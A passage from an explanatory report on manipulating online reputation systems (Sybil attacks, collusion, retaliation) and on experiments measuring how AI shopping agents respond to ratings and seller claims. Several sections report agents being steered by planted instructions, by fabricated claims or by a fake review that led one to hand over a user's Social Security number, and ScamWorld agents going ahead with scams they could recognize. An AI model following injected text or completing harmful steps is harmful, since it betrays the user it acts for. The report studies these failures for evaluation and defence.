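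Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks who someone is and issues one pseudonym per person for a given marketplace. Cryptography prevents the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Players can still take ordinary names, but others then have good reason to distrust them. This would deal with whitewashing and most Sybil attacks, although a determined cheat could borrow other people's identities to obtain more pseudonyms. It would not stop a group of friends from colluding under their own pseudonyms.

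### Why equal treatment lets copies in

An operator that cannot limit identities might look for a Sybilproof scoring rule, under which nobody can improve their standing by creating more identities. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric rule is Sybilproof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score.

A trust graph represents each member of a marketplace as a point, with an arrow from one member to another wherever the first has vouched for the second. A scoring rule uses the graph to give each member a score. The rule is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, so that swapping two members' names also swaps their scores. Counting the arrows that point to a member is a symmetric rule. Symmetry sounds fair, and *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021)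 lists a version of it among the properties that any reasonable rule should have.

Suppose a marketplace has four members. Ben, Cal and Dee have vouched for Ana, and Ana has vouched for Ben. Nobody has vouched for Cal or Dee. A rule that scores members by how many others have vouched for them gives Ana 3, Ben 1, and Cal and Dee 0 each.

Dee registers four new identities, Ana-2, Ben-2, Cal-2 and Dee-2, and has them vouch for one another in the same pattern as the original four. The graph now has two identical halves with no arrows between them. Swapping each member's name with their double's leaves the graph unchanged, so a symmetric rule must give Ana-2 the same score as Ana. Because Dee controls Ana-2, Dee has moved from joint last to joint first without a voucher from any honest member.

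The argument relies only on the rule's symmetry, so it applies to every symmetric rule that ranks some member above another. A rule might lower all scores when the graph doubles in size, but it would have to lower the scores of Ana and Ana-2 equally.

Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule can protect the ranking even if the attacker may add only one identity. This version may matter more in practice, because copying a marketplace with a million members would take a million accounts.

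PageRank, the method behind Google's early search rankings, shows how much one extra identity can raise a score. It is based on a surfer who clicks links at random, with a typical 15% chance at each step of jumping to a random page instead. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. If a page's owner adds a second page and links the two only to each other, the surfer goes back and forth between them until the next jump. Each arrival at the first page then leads to 1 / (1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6, visits on average, compared with one if the surfer would otherwise not have returned. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) report in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* that this trick can often multiply a page's score by 3 to 4.

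Hopcroft and Sheldon also note that Cheng and Friedman's requirement is very strong, because it rules out even a small improvement in rank. An operator may be content to limit the damage. An operator could also give up symmetry and measure trust from one buyer's position. This works because no arrows lead from that buyer to Dee's copy of the market.

Scoring from a fixed viewpoint does not prevent every Sybil attack. Suppose Ana does the scoring, and Dee has done some real work for her. If Cal then does some work for Dee, a rule that rewards every contribution should give Cal some credit in Ana's scores. But Dee can replace Cal with a fake identity and an invented record of the same work, and a rule that ignores names has to give the fake identity the same credit. Seuken and Parkes (2011) concluded from an argument of this kind that the attacker gains credit for work that was never done.

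Stannat and colleagues objected that Dee's real work for Ana is part of the effort the attack requires. Once they counted it, the impossibility result no longer held, and they write that Seuken and Parkes agreed. The attack still works, but a designer can try to limit how much false reputation an attacker gains from each unit of real work.

### Rings, rivals and retaliation

These results have little bearing on collusion, because colluders are real raters, not fake identities. In ballot stuffing, raters give a seller undeserved praise. In bad-mouthing, they give a rival undeserved bad marks. Both do the most damage when the target has few ratings. Five false one-star ratings lower a 4.6 average to 3.9 if it is based on 20 ratings, but only to 4.5 if it is based on 200.

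In a rating exchange ring, members give one another good ratings. If ten sellers each praise the other nine, they produce 90 ratings, nine for each seller. They can also buy cheap items from one another so that each rating is tied to a real payment. But a ring is harder to enlarge than a set of fake accounts, because every new member has to be a real person who does a share of the work and keeps the arrangement secret.

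Rewards for honest rating can also give raters a reason to collude. In peer prediction, the operator pays each rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's report. Loiseau gives an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer has a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. The probability that another buyer will report a good experience is 71% if the first buyer had a good experience and 54% if they had a bad one. The payment rule scores a rater by the logarithm of the probability that their report implied for the other rater's actual report, so a lower probability means a larger penalty. If everyone else is honest, a rater maximizes their expected payment by reporting honestly.

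But always reporting "good" is also stable, as Loiseau notes, because no rater gains by being the only one to stop. He considers this outcome less likely, but the average penalty is lower, at 0.34 in his example compared with 0.63 if everyone is honest. Raters who can talk to each other therefore have a reason to agree to always report "good".

Ratings can become coordinated without any agreement among raters. On early eBay, a buyer who left a complaint could expect one in return. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, urged users to give negative feedback when warranted, apparently because they were withholding it for fear of retaliation. They also describe a buyer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque from the seller for more than the purchase price, along with a request not to leave a negative comment.

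*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites an analysis that found eBay feedback was overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal. Fear of retaliation could explain this pattern, and it would hide the sales that readers most need to know about. Reciprocity alone does not prove such fear, however, since a smooth sale pleases both sides.

Suppose 10% of a good seller's buyers and 30% of a bad seller's buyers are unhappy, and every happy buyer leaves a positive rating. If all the unhappy buyers leave negative ratings, the two sellers have 90% and 70% positive ratings. If two-thirds of each seller's unhappy buyers leave no rating, the figures rise to 96% and 88%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 9 even though every rating is sincere. Hiding both ratings until the buyer and seller have each submitted one removes the threat of retaliation, at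 least for that sale.

### Telling a ring from a fan club

Fake accounts and collusion rings both tend to form groups with many internal ratings and few links to the rest of the market. Many detection methods look for such groups by starting from accounts that the operator trusts and following links at random for a few steps, around 10 to 15 in a network of a million members. These walks soon spread across the honest part of the network but seldom cross the few links to an attacker's accounts, so the methods treat accounts that the walks rarely reach as suspect.

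Mohaisen and Kim note that such methods assume attackers have few links to honest members, and honest members don't split into large groups with few links between them. The second assumption fails wherever people with an unusual interest mostly deal with one another. Forty collectors of antique fountain pens who trade among themselves and sincerely praise each other's pens may produce the same pattern of ratings as forty colluders.

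In *graph theory and sybil attack*, a 2019 exchange on a cryptography mailing list, Jerry Leichter expected buyers to form many legitimate closed groups. jamesd replied that real fans of one musician probably like other musicians too, and so have links outside the group. Leichter thought only experiment could settle the question and predicted plenty of false alarms. Neither offered data, but jamesd's suggestion could be tested on a platform's records. Attackers could also use it, by having members of a ring rate a few outsiders to look normal.

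False alarms are a serious problem if rings are rare. Suppose a market has 1,000 dense groups, of which 50 are rings, and a detector flags 90% of the rings and 10% of the sincere groups. It flags 45 rings and 95 sincere groups, so about two-thirds of the flagged groups are sincere. That may be acceptable if a person reviews each case, but not if the operator deletes the ratings automatically.

In simulations with synthetic data, Prost gave each account several measures of reputation and based its overall rank on the weakest one. Rings and networks of fake identities lost rank once they grew beyond a small size, but the ranks of honest accounts also reflected their quality less accurately.

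### A thousand agents on one model

Suppose a thousand people each have an AI agent that buys things and rates the sellers, and all the agents run on the same language model. If the model tends to overrate something, such as a long and confident product description, all thousand ratings may contain the same error. This can happen even though the agents are neither Sybils nor colluding, since each acts for a different person and none communicates with another or has any interest in the seller's score.

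The damage depends on how strongly the agents' errors are correlated. If any two agents' errors have correlation *r*, the average of *n* ratings is as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ratings.

| Correlation between any two agents' errors | Independent ratings that 1,000 agents are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

If agents' ratings have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, even a million of them provide no more information than ten independent ratings. A reader who sees "4.8 stars from 1,000 ratings" can't tell how correlated those ratings are.

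Attackers can also exploit this correlation. A seller who finds wording that the model overrates can collect a thousand inflated ratings without registering an account or paying anyone. Limiting each person to one account does not prevent this, and neither does checking that each rater bought the item. Peer prediction might make the problem worse by rewarding the agents for agreeing with one another.

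There is some evidence that language models err in the same direction, since the models Meng and colleagues tested tended to accept most reviews as real. But spotting fake reviews is a different task from rating a purchase, and the result does not show how large *r* would be. Copies of one model are presumably more alike than different models are, although their users' instructions and experiences differ.

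The correlation should also depend on what the agents are rating. A thousand agents reporting whether a thousand parcels arrived by Tuesday provide nearly a thousand separate facts, because each arrival is a matter of record. The shared model matters much more when agents judge whether a written report is insightful. A platform that counted all agents on one model as a single rater would discard the delivery records along with the shared error. It would also need to know which model each agent runs on. An agent's operator could lie about that, and a platform that sees only messages would have trouble checking, much as Douceur's computers had trouble telling one remote party from another.

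A platform could estimate the error shared by agents on one model by comparing how often they agree with each other with how often they agree with people, or with agents on other models, about the same items. Extra agreement among the agents would be a warning sign but not proof of error, since they might all have read the product's specifications more carefully than the human buyers did.

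## How much weight AI agents give to ratings

A false rating helps an attacker only if readers respond to it. Akesson and colleagues measured how shoppers respond, and other researchers have since run comparable experiments on AI agents. Most of the agents tested followed ratings closely. In the one experiment that gave people the same choices, most agents followed ratings far more closely than the people did.

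### Two products in two tabs

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) made that direct comparison in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. They built ABxLab, a tool that alters web pages before an agent sees them, and used it on a mock online shop. An agent began each trial with two product pages open in separate tabs and an instruction to add the best product to the cart. The main experiment used 50 pairs of products, each pair from a single category. The shop showed ratings as percentages. Within a pair, ratings differed by at most 10 points and prices by at most 50%. In two-thirds of the trials, ABxLab also inserted a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" under one product's title.

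The team ran over 80,000 trials on 17 models: GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 in three sizes each, GPT-4o in two, o3, o4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, and DeepSeek R1. For comparison, 30 people each made 50 choices from the same pairs.

The team reports the effect of a higher rating as the gap, in percentage points, between the two products' chances of selection. A gap of 80 points means the better-rated product is chosen about 90% of the time and the other about 10%. For 14 of the 17 models, the gap was between 34 and 81 points. For people it was 5 points, which is not statistically significant. The table shows some of the results, with "n.s." for those that are not significant.

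| Chooser | Better rating | Lower price, ratings differ | Lower price, ratings equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4 (n.s.) | 55.5 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 (n.s.) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 (n.s.) | −0.9 (n.s.) | 1.3 (n.s.) |
| People | 5.0 (n.s.) | 9.4 (n.s.) | not tested |

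GPT-4.1 Nano ignored ratings because it almost always bought the product it viewed first.

The human figure is imprecise because it comes from only 30 people. People also have their own tastes, such as disliking the look of the better-rated headphones or wanting a particular brand, and these dilute the average effect of the rating. The agents had no information about what their user wanted, so they had little besides the rating and the price to base a choice on. Still, these differences don't easily explain why the effect was 5 points for people and 60 or 80 for agents.

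When the ratings were equal, most agents relied more on price. GPT-5's gap in favour of the cheaper product rose from 24.5 points to 75.5, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 30.2 to 93.2. When the team made the prices equal too, the inserted sentences had more influence, and their average effect on GPT-5 rose from 13 points in the main experiment to 53. Cherep and colleagues infer that agents check the rating first, then the price, then the seller's text. Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't fit this account, since its response to price did not grow. The pairs with equal ratings also used different products from the main experiment, which may explain part of the change.

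If the account is roughly right, rating inflation gives popularity claims more influence on agents, because as more products share the same high score, an agent more often has to choose on some other basis.

The team also gave six of the models a description of the user. When the instructions said that the user "doesn't put much stock in what other customers think", ratings lost most of their influence and price gained some. Saying that the user values highly rated products had the opposite effect. Cherep and colleagues compare these descriptions to switches that reorganize the whole decision. A user who wants an agent to be slightly more sceptical of ratings may therefore get one that hardly considers them.

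### Whether the size of the lead matters

In a further test, the ABxLab team paired products with a wide range of price and rating differences. Being cheaper helped a product, but being much cheaper helped it little more. The team concludes that agents respond almost entirely to which product is ahead, and little to the size of its lead. The evidence for this is stronger for price than for ratings. The team reports that a one-point difference in rating rarely had much effect, but if that means one point on the shop's 100-point scale, the difference is too small to show whether larger ones matter more.

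Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found that a small lead in star ratings can outweigh a famous brand name. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to choose between skincare products from a famous brand and from invented brands. When the products differed only in name, the models chose the invented brand 6% of the time. They chose it 64% of the time when its rating was 0.1 stars higher, and 77% when it was 0.2 stars higher. Larger leads did not increase this share further. Chu and Hou estimate by interpolation that a lead of 0.075 stars is enough for the invented brand to be chosen half the time.

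That estimate averages over three models whose results differed widely. With a lead of 0.1 stars, the invented brand won 92% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 83% on Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Claude, it won no more than about 43% of the time at any lead tested.

If an agent nearly always picks the product with the higher score, an attacker needs only a small lead. A typical product from the Facebook groups has 45 reviews and 4.4 stars, and ten more five-star ratings would put it just above a rival with 4.5. With such an agent, those ten ratings could win most of the rival's sales, and a bigger campaign would gain little more.

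### Ratings and review counts in a simulated shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, also varied the number of reviews. Their simulated shop, ACES, shows an agent eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled the products' positions, changed prices, ratings and review counts by random amounts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" at random. Because the changes to ratings are unrelated to anything else on the page, any effect they have on choices must come from the ratings.

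The team then fitted a standard statistical model of choice, in which a product's utility is the sum of contributions from its position, labels, price, rating and number of reviews. The probability of choosing a product is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its utility. For GPT-4.1, one star adds 8.3 to the utility, so a tenth of a star adds 0.83 and multiplies the odds of selection by *e*^0.83, or about 2.3. An extra tenth of a star would therefore raise a product's chance of selection from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 20% (odds of 2.3 to 9).

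| Model | A 10% chance of selection after gaining 0.1 stars | Price rise that 0.1 stars offset | Price rise that twice as many reviews offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4% | about a third | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.3% | 67% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.0% | about a quarter | 17% |

The three models differ greatly in how much they would pay for a higher rating, but for all of them the fitted figures imply that tripling the number of reviews is worth about as much as adding a tenth of a star to the rating.

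Yet agents sometimes passed over a product with a slightly higher rating. In a separate test, the listings were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated listing 28.7% of the time, GPT-4.1 about 15% and the older GPT-4o 71.7%. Position on the page is probably part of the reason. According to the fitted statistical model, Claude Sonnet 4 is five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner.

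Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, used a similar design to test whether agents trust a rating more when more reviews support it. They asked twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels, with ratings of 3.9, 4.3 or 4.7 stars and 45, 420 or 2,100 reviews. Across all the models, a hotel's chance of being recommended was 31.6 percentage points higher with 4.7 stars than with 3.9, and 8.3 points higher with 2,100 reviews than with 45. Taken together, the models also gave the rating more weight when the hotel had more reviews.

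A rating of 4.3 gained only 10.1 points over a 3.9, so most of the benefit came from the step from 4.3 to 4.7. An agent that always chose the top-rated hotel would produce a similar pattern, because a 4.3 would lose whenever a 4.7 was on the list, so this result doesn't show that agents care about the size of a lead.

The number of reviews affected the models' recommendations, but the models rarely mentioned it in their explanations. A user who reads the explanation would not learn how much the review count had mattered.

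### Putting a price on a seller's claim

Selection rates can't exceed 100%, so they can hide differences in influence. Two sentences that make an agent choose a product 98% and 100% of the time look similarly powerful, even if one is much harder to outweigh. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) address this by measuring influence in money, a method they call price-equivalent auditing.

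One experiment starts with two products that have the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, and adds a sentence to one product's description. The price of that product then rises in steps, up to 26% above the other, to test how often the agent still picks it. The sentence's price equivalent is the premium at which the agent picks that product only half the time. Each product carries the sentence equally often and appears first equally often, so a habit of picking the first option doesn't favour either description.

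When headphones were priced equally, GPT-4o chose the ones with the test sentence in at least 95% of trials for each of six kinds of sentence. The sentences' price equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%, less than a neutral factual sentence at 2.0%. "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" was worth 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair. A top-seller claim citing over 100,000 customers was worth 21.4%, while one citing over 1,000 was worth only 1.3%.

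The agent also responded somewhat to whether a claim was relevant to the product. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on coffee machines.

These figures measure how much a popularity claim or an endorsement in the listing is worth, in money, when two products have the same star rating. Ratings were equal throughout, so the figures don't show what a higher rating would be worth. The same method could measure that by giving one product an extra tenth of a star and raising its price.

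A price equivalent also depends on how strongly the agent responds to price. Amazon's Nova Micro picked the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the price gap was 10%. It kept choosing products with the strongest popularity claims at more than double the price, probably more because it responds weakly to price than because the claims influence it. The strong best-seller claim was equivalent to a price difference of 1.8% for Claude Sonnet and 13.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, both of which respond strongly to price. The exact values are uncertain because the study used only six pairs of products per category, and rewording the task moved some results by up to 8 percentage points.

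Chu and Hou instead measure how many stars a claim is worth. They kept the invented skincare brand's rating equal to the famous brand's and added a made-up endorsement that cited dermatologists and a peer-reviewed clinical trial. The invented brand then won 73.3% of trials. In the earlier experiment, it had won 64.3% with a lead of 0.1 stars and 76.7% with a lead of 0.2 stars, so by interpolation the endorsement was worth 0.17 stars. By the same method, it was worth a 15.3% price cut or 1.9 times as many reviews. A popularity claim that mentioned thousands of positive reviews was worth 0.08 stars.

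Buecheler and colleagues point out that Chu and Hou tested claims and prices in separate experiments, so an agent never had to weigh one against the other. The conversion to stars is also weak because the win rate hardly rises beyond a lead of 0.2 stars, so a difference of a few percentage points in how often a claim wins could greatly change its value in stars. The figure of 0.17 stars is a rough average over three models, and the endorsement won between 55% and 99% of trials depending on the model. Even so, it is close to the 0.2 stars by which recruited reviewers raised the average of new reviews in the Facebook campaigns, and writing an endorsement is free.

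### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. The hotel audit by Baig and colleagues included Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but mostly pools their results with those of much older and smaller models, such as Llama 3.2 3B. All twelve models favoured higher-rated hotels. When the researchers sent the same request five times, the Claude models recommended the same hotel each time. A thousand travellers who sent such a model the same request and list would probably all get the same recommendation.

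*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on choices between real New York hotels. Five small models nearly always chose the first hotel listed. For 20 of the others, Kireyev could estimate how much they would pay for one extra point on a ten-point review scale, at a nightly rate of $250. These estimates ranged from $68 to $1,071, with a median of $269. Published estimates for human guests range from zero to about $61.

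More capable models chose more consistently, but they didn't systematically value reviews more or less than weaker models did. Within one family, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for the extra rating point, GPT-5.4 Mini $222 and GPT-5.4 Nano $500.

The dollar amounts also depend on how the researcher asks. When Phi-4 Mini had to reason in writing before it answered, its valuation fell from $1,020 to $147. The human estimates are a rough guide because they come from studies of hotel prices and bookings, not from people making the same choices. GPT-5.4 would pay about 43% more for the equivalent of half a star, whereas GPT-4.1 in ACES would pay 67% more for a tenth of a star. The gap might reflect progress between models, differences between hotels and household goods, or the different ways the two experiments presented the options.

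More reasoning does not reliably make agents less responsive to other people's opinions. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that a cue of social approval raised how often agents chose a product from about 50% to 96% when they didn't reason first, and to 98% when they were set to reason at length. Reasoning slightly reduced the effect of a preselected option, which agents accepted 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with it. An agent that reasons longer may see a default as arbitrary but other buyers' approval as a good reason to buy.

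### Sensitivity and error

These experiments all measure sensitivity, which is how much an agent's choices change when a rating changes. Few can also measure error, which is how far those choices fall short of the best ones the agent could have made for its user with the information it had.

Suppose two products cost the same and differ only in their ratings, and the better-rated one is actually better 57% of the time, as de Langhe estimated for Amazon. An agent that always chooses the better-rated product is right 57% of the time, while one that chooses it only 57% of the time, in proportion to the evidence, is right 51% of the time (0.57² + 0.43²). When nothing else separates the options, an agent does best by always choosing the better-rated product, even if ratings predict quality only slightly better than chance. A gap of 81 points would then be closer to ideal than a gap of 5.

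The products in ABxLab also differed in price, so always following the rating there could mean paying up to 50% more for a slightly higher score. That is an error if the likely improvement in quality is worth less to the user than the extra money. For example, an agent that pays $107 for an extra review point is overspending if the guest would pay only $30 for it. But another guest might gladly pay $107, and the agents in these experiments mostly had no information about what their users would pay.

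A lead in average rating is also less reliable when it rests on few ratings. If individual ratings typically deviate from their average by about one star, the average of 10 ratings is uncertain by about 0.3 stars and the average of 1,000 by about 0.03. A lead of 0.1 stars is mostly noise in the first case and probably real in the second. An experiment must vary both the rating and the count to detect whether an agent wrongly treats the two cases alike. ABxLab did not vary the count. ACES did, but its statistical model adds the effects of rating and count separately, so it cannot show whether agents discount a rating that rests on few reviews. The hotel audit shows that agents discount such ratings on average, but not whether they discount them enough.

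ACES found some choices that are errors by any standard. Agents sometimes passed over the better-rated of two otherwise identical listings, which means they gave the rating too little weight. They also sometimes preferred a product because of its place on a shuffled page, which is irrelevant to the choice.

The experiments provide the least evidence about errors caused by manipulated ratings. The researchers set or selected the ratings without an independent measure of quality, so no choice could turn out well or badly for the buyer. None of the tests involved ratings posted to deceive. Measuring this kind of error would require products of known quality, like those in Akesson and colleagues' shop, where Which? had already identified the worst one. A researcher could inflate that product's rating, keep everything else the same, and count how many more agents buy it.

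## Whether AI agents inherit the weaknesses of ratings

If attackers can move ratings and agents follow ratings, it seems that attackers can steer agents. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A seller can move the score for less than the extra sales are worth.
2. The agent's choice follows the score.
3. The agent does not discount the score for manipulation.
4. So whoever moves the score moves the agent's choice.

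No premise holds everywhere, and researchers have tested the one about discounting least directly.

### Whether moving the score pays

Agents that react strongly to small leads in ratings make fake reviews more profitable. Ten fake reviews can lift a typical product from the Facebook groups, which has 45 reviews and 4.4 stars, past a rival with 4.5 stars. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, He and colleagues' break-even figure is 2.4 extra sales per fake review, so the seller needs 24 extra sales to pay for all ten.

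Cherep and colleagues measured a rating effect of 81 points for o4 Mini and 5 points for people. At those effects, the seller recovers the cost from 30 buyers who use an agent like o4 Mini, or from 480 who don't use one. The estimate for people is imprecise, but even if they responded four times as strongly, the seller would need 120 buyers who choose for themselves.

A long record of honest ratings makes the attack more expensive. With 1,000 honest reviews, the same product needs about 200 fake ones to reach 4.5, and 480 extra sales to pay for them. In other systems, such as ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents, posting a rating costs almost nothing. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the standard's only built-in barrier to self-rating is easy to bypass.

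A seller can also exploit a good score without faking any ratings. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both the buyers and the sellers. In each round, a seller privately chose whether to make a good or a poor item, and chose which quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, and learned the true quality only after paying. New ratings became visible after a delay. When reputation was the only safeguard, sellers sold poor items as good ones. A buyer's agent in such a market can be cheated even if the seller's record is accurate, because the record describes earlier sales.

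### Whether the choice follows the score

Most agents follow ratings when they compare listings side by side, although a user's instructions can change that. Ratings may matter less when agents negotiate with one another.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which assistant agents search for restaurants or contractors on behalf of customers, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. The assistants accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely accepted the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The market had no ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether the assistants would have chosen a seller with a better score over one that replied faster. But if assistants behave the same way in real markets, a seller might gain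 more by replying quickly than by buying reviews.

### Fabricated praise in Magentic Marketplace

Bansal and colleagues used the same market to test whether false claims mislead assistants. Some businesses added invented awards and certifications to their descriptions. Others claimed over 50,000 satisfied customers and a number-one rating, and quoted made-up reviews. A third group warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and a fourth planted text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. The team measured the average number of payments, out of a possible three, that went to the dishonest business.

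| Assistant's model | Fabricated credentials and reviews | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect, typically under 1 payment | Little effect, typically under 1 payment |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect, typically under 1 payment | 1.6 payments in the restaurant market with the strongest version |
| GPT-4o | More payments | Often all payments |
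| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | More payments, with particularly strong effects | Often all payments |

Two tests from 2026 also support the objection that better models see through crude claims, since each found a model that resisted completely. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 308 cases each in which an attacker had manipulated web content to win the model's endorsement. The attacks never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 31.4% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) covers 6,156 shopping runs with nine models. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs, though Claude Opus never did.

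Newer models are not necessarily more resistant, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics in Magentic Marketplace, while its successor had the highest failure rate in the study by Chen and colleagues. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they give no reason to assume that the next release will fix the problem.

More importantly, these tests use popularity claims and other text written by an interested party, and none of them corrupts a score that a platform holds. The fabricated reviews in Magentic Marketplace appeared in the businesses' own descriptions. A model can learn to ignore such text and lose little, because any seller can write it, whether the product is good or bad. A platform's average of 4.6 looks the same whether satisfied buyers produced it or the seller paid for it. A model that ignores sellers' praise may even rely more on the rating, because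 it has less other information to use.

Few experiments appear to have altered a platform's ratings or planted fake reviews and then counted what agents buy. *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?*, by Kankaala for the security company F-Secure, describes a test that comes close. Kankaala built a mock marketplace and added a product review that promised a discount code on an outside website. In 12 of 100 runs, a shopping agent looking for a spring coat visited the website and entered the user's name, date of birth and Social Security number.

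The agent in this test followed a false review as if it were an instruction. The test did not measure whether the review changed which coat the agent bought. The agent was deliberately easy to fool, with a small model and vague instructions, and F-Secure has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Ratings that the merchant supplies

A platform's rating is no different from a popularity claim if merchants can fill in the rating themselves. An agent that shops from a product feed may see only an average rating, and not whether the platform computed it from its own buyers' reports, an outside review company collected it, or the merchant typed it in.

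In the last case, a merchant can write "4.8" as easily as "loved by thousands", but the number has the same format as a figure that someone has checked. An agent that distrusts advertising language therefore has no cue to distrust it. If every merchant could enter 4.8 without risk, good and bad sellers would do so equally often, and the number's likelihood ratio would be 1, meaning it would not help the agent tell them apart.

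Accepting merchants' figures can be reasonable, because a small shop may have years of real reviews on its own website and none anywhere else. The usefulness of those figures depends on whether the service asks for the underlying reviews, checks them against orders, and tells the agent where the rating came from. Each service sets its own rules on this, so the same field can be anywhere from highly informative to meaningless, depending on the feed.

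### Whether agents read everything they could

A common reply to the argument that AI agents inherit the weaknesses of ratings is that an agent doesn't get tired. It can read 2,000 reviews where a person reads three, compare ratings across websites and run statistical tests on them.

The statistical part of this reply is stronger than it looks, because an agent that judges single reviews poorly can still detect that many of a product's reviews are fake. Suppose it flags 60% of fake reviews but also 40% of honest ones. Among 1,000 reviews, it will flag about 40% if all are honest and 48% if two-fifths are fake, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. With 45 reviews, the same gap could easily be luck. The method also requires the agent to wrongly flag the same share of honest reviews for every product.

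It fails altogether if the agent cannot detect fakes better than chance, because no number of random guesses will reveal a fake. The models that Meng and colleagues tested did about as well as chance.

Agents also seem to search less thoroughly than the reply assumes. Most models in Magentic Marketplace contacted only a small fraction of the available businesses, however many the search returned. In the larger restaurant market, expanding the list from 3 results to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business, but models that explored more did not choose better.

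### Fake shops in November 2026

Reports before the 2026 Christmas season suggest that the same gap between ability and habit affects real shoppers. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* describes scammers using AI to make convincing copies of real shops, which agents often cannot tell from the originals.

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky websites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Some of these sites impersonated real retailers, and others used the names of defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% made no comment and 9% warned against it. Smaller brands were the most likely to be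 replaced by a scam site.

These chatbots were recommending shops, not reading corrupted ratings. But the people running a fake shop write its reviews, so an agent has to look beyond the shop's own pages for an independent score.

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents inherit the weaknesses of ratings. They built working copies of 363 reported scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as buying an item or booking a rental. Every site showed some sign of the fraud before the final step. For example, one rental site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent.

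Agents completed the harmful step in 492 of 2,262 runs, or 22%. The rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Yet when asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same models recognized 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. A one-sentence warning in the user's request that some websites may be scams cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points for the three models that received it.

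Few of the deceived agents investigated. After the warning sign appeared, they typically took two more actions before completing the harmful step, and only 13 of the 492 opened an About, terms, reviews or contact page. When the team explicitly allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs.

Fake reviews do not seem to have caused these failures. When the team removed the invented reviews, trust seals and staff pages from some sites, agents fell for the scams slightly more often, though the difference could be due to chance. Most deceived agents that expressed a concern cited the user's request to justify going ahead. They treated "book this flat" as permission to accept any terms the site imposed.

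The experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that agents can be cheated even when they are able to check. It had no human comparison group, so it does not show that agents are easier to cheat than people. Corrupted ratings may be harder to catch than these scams, because nothing on the page needs to look wrong.

### What discounting would have to do

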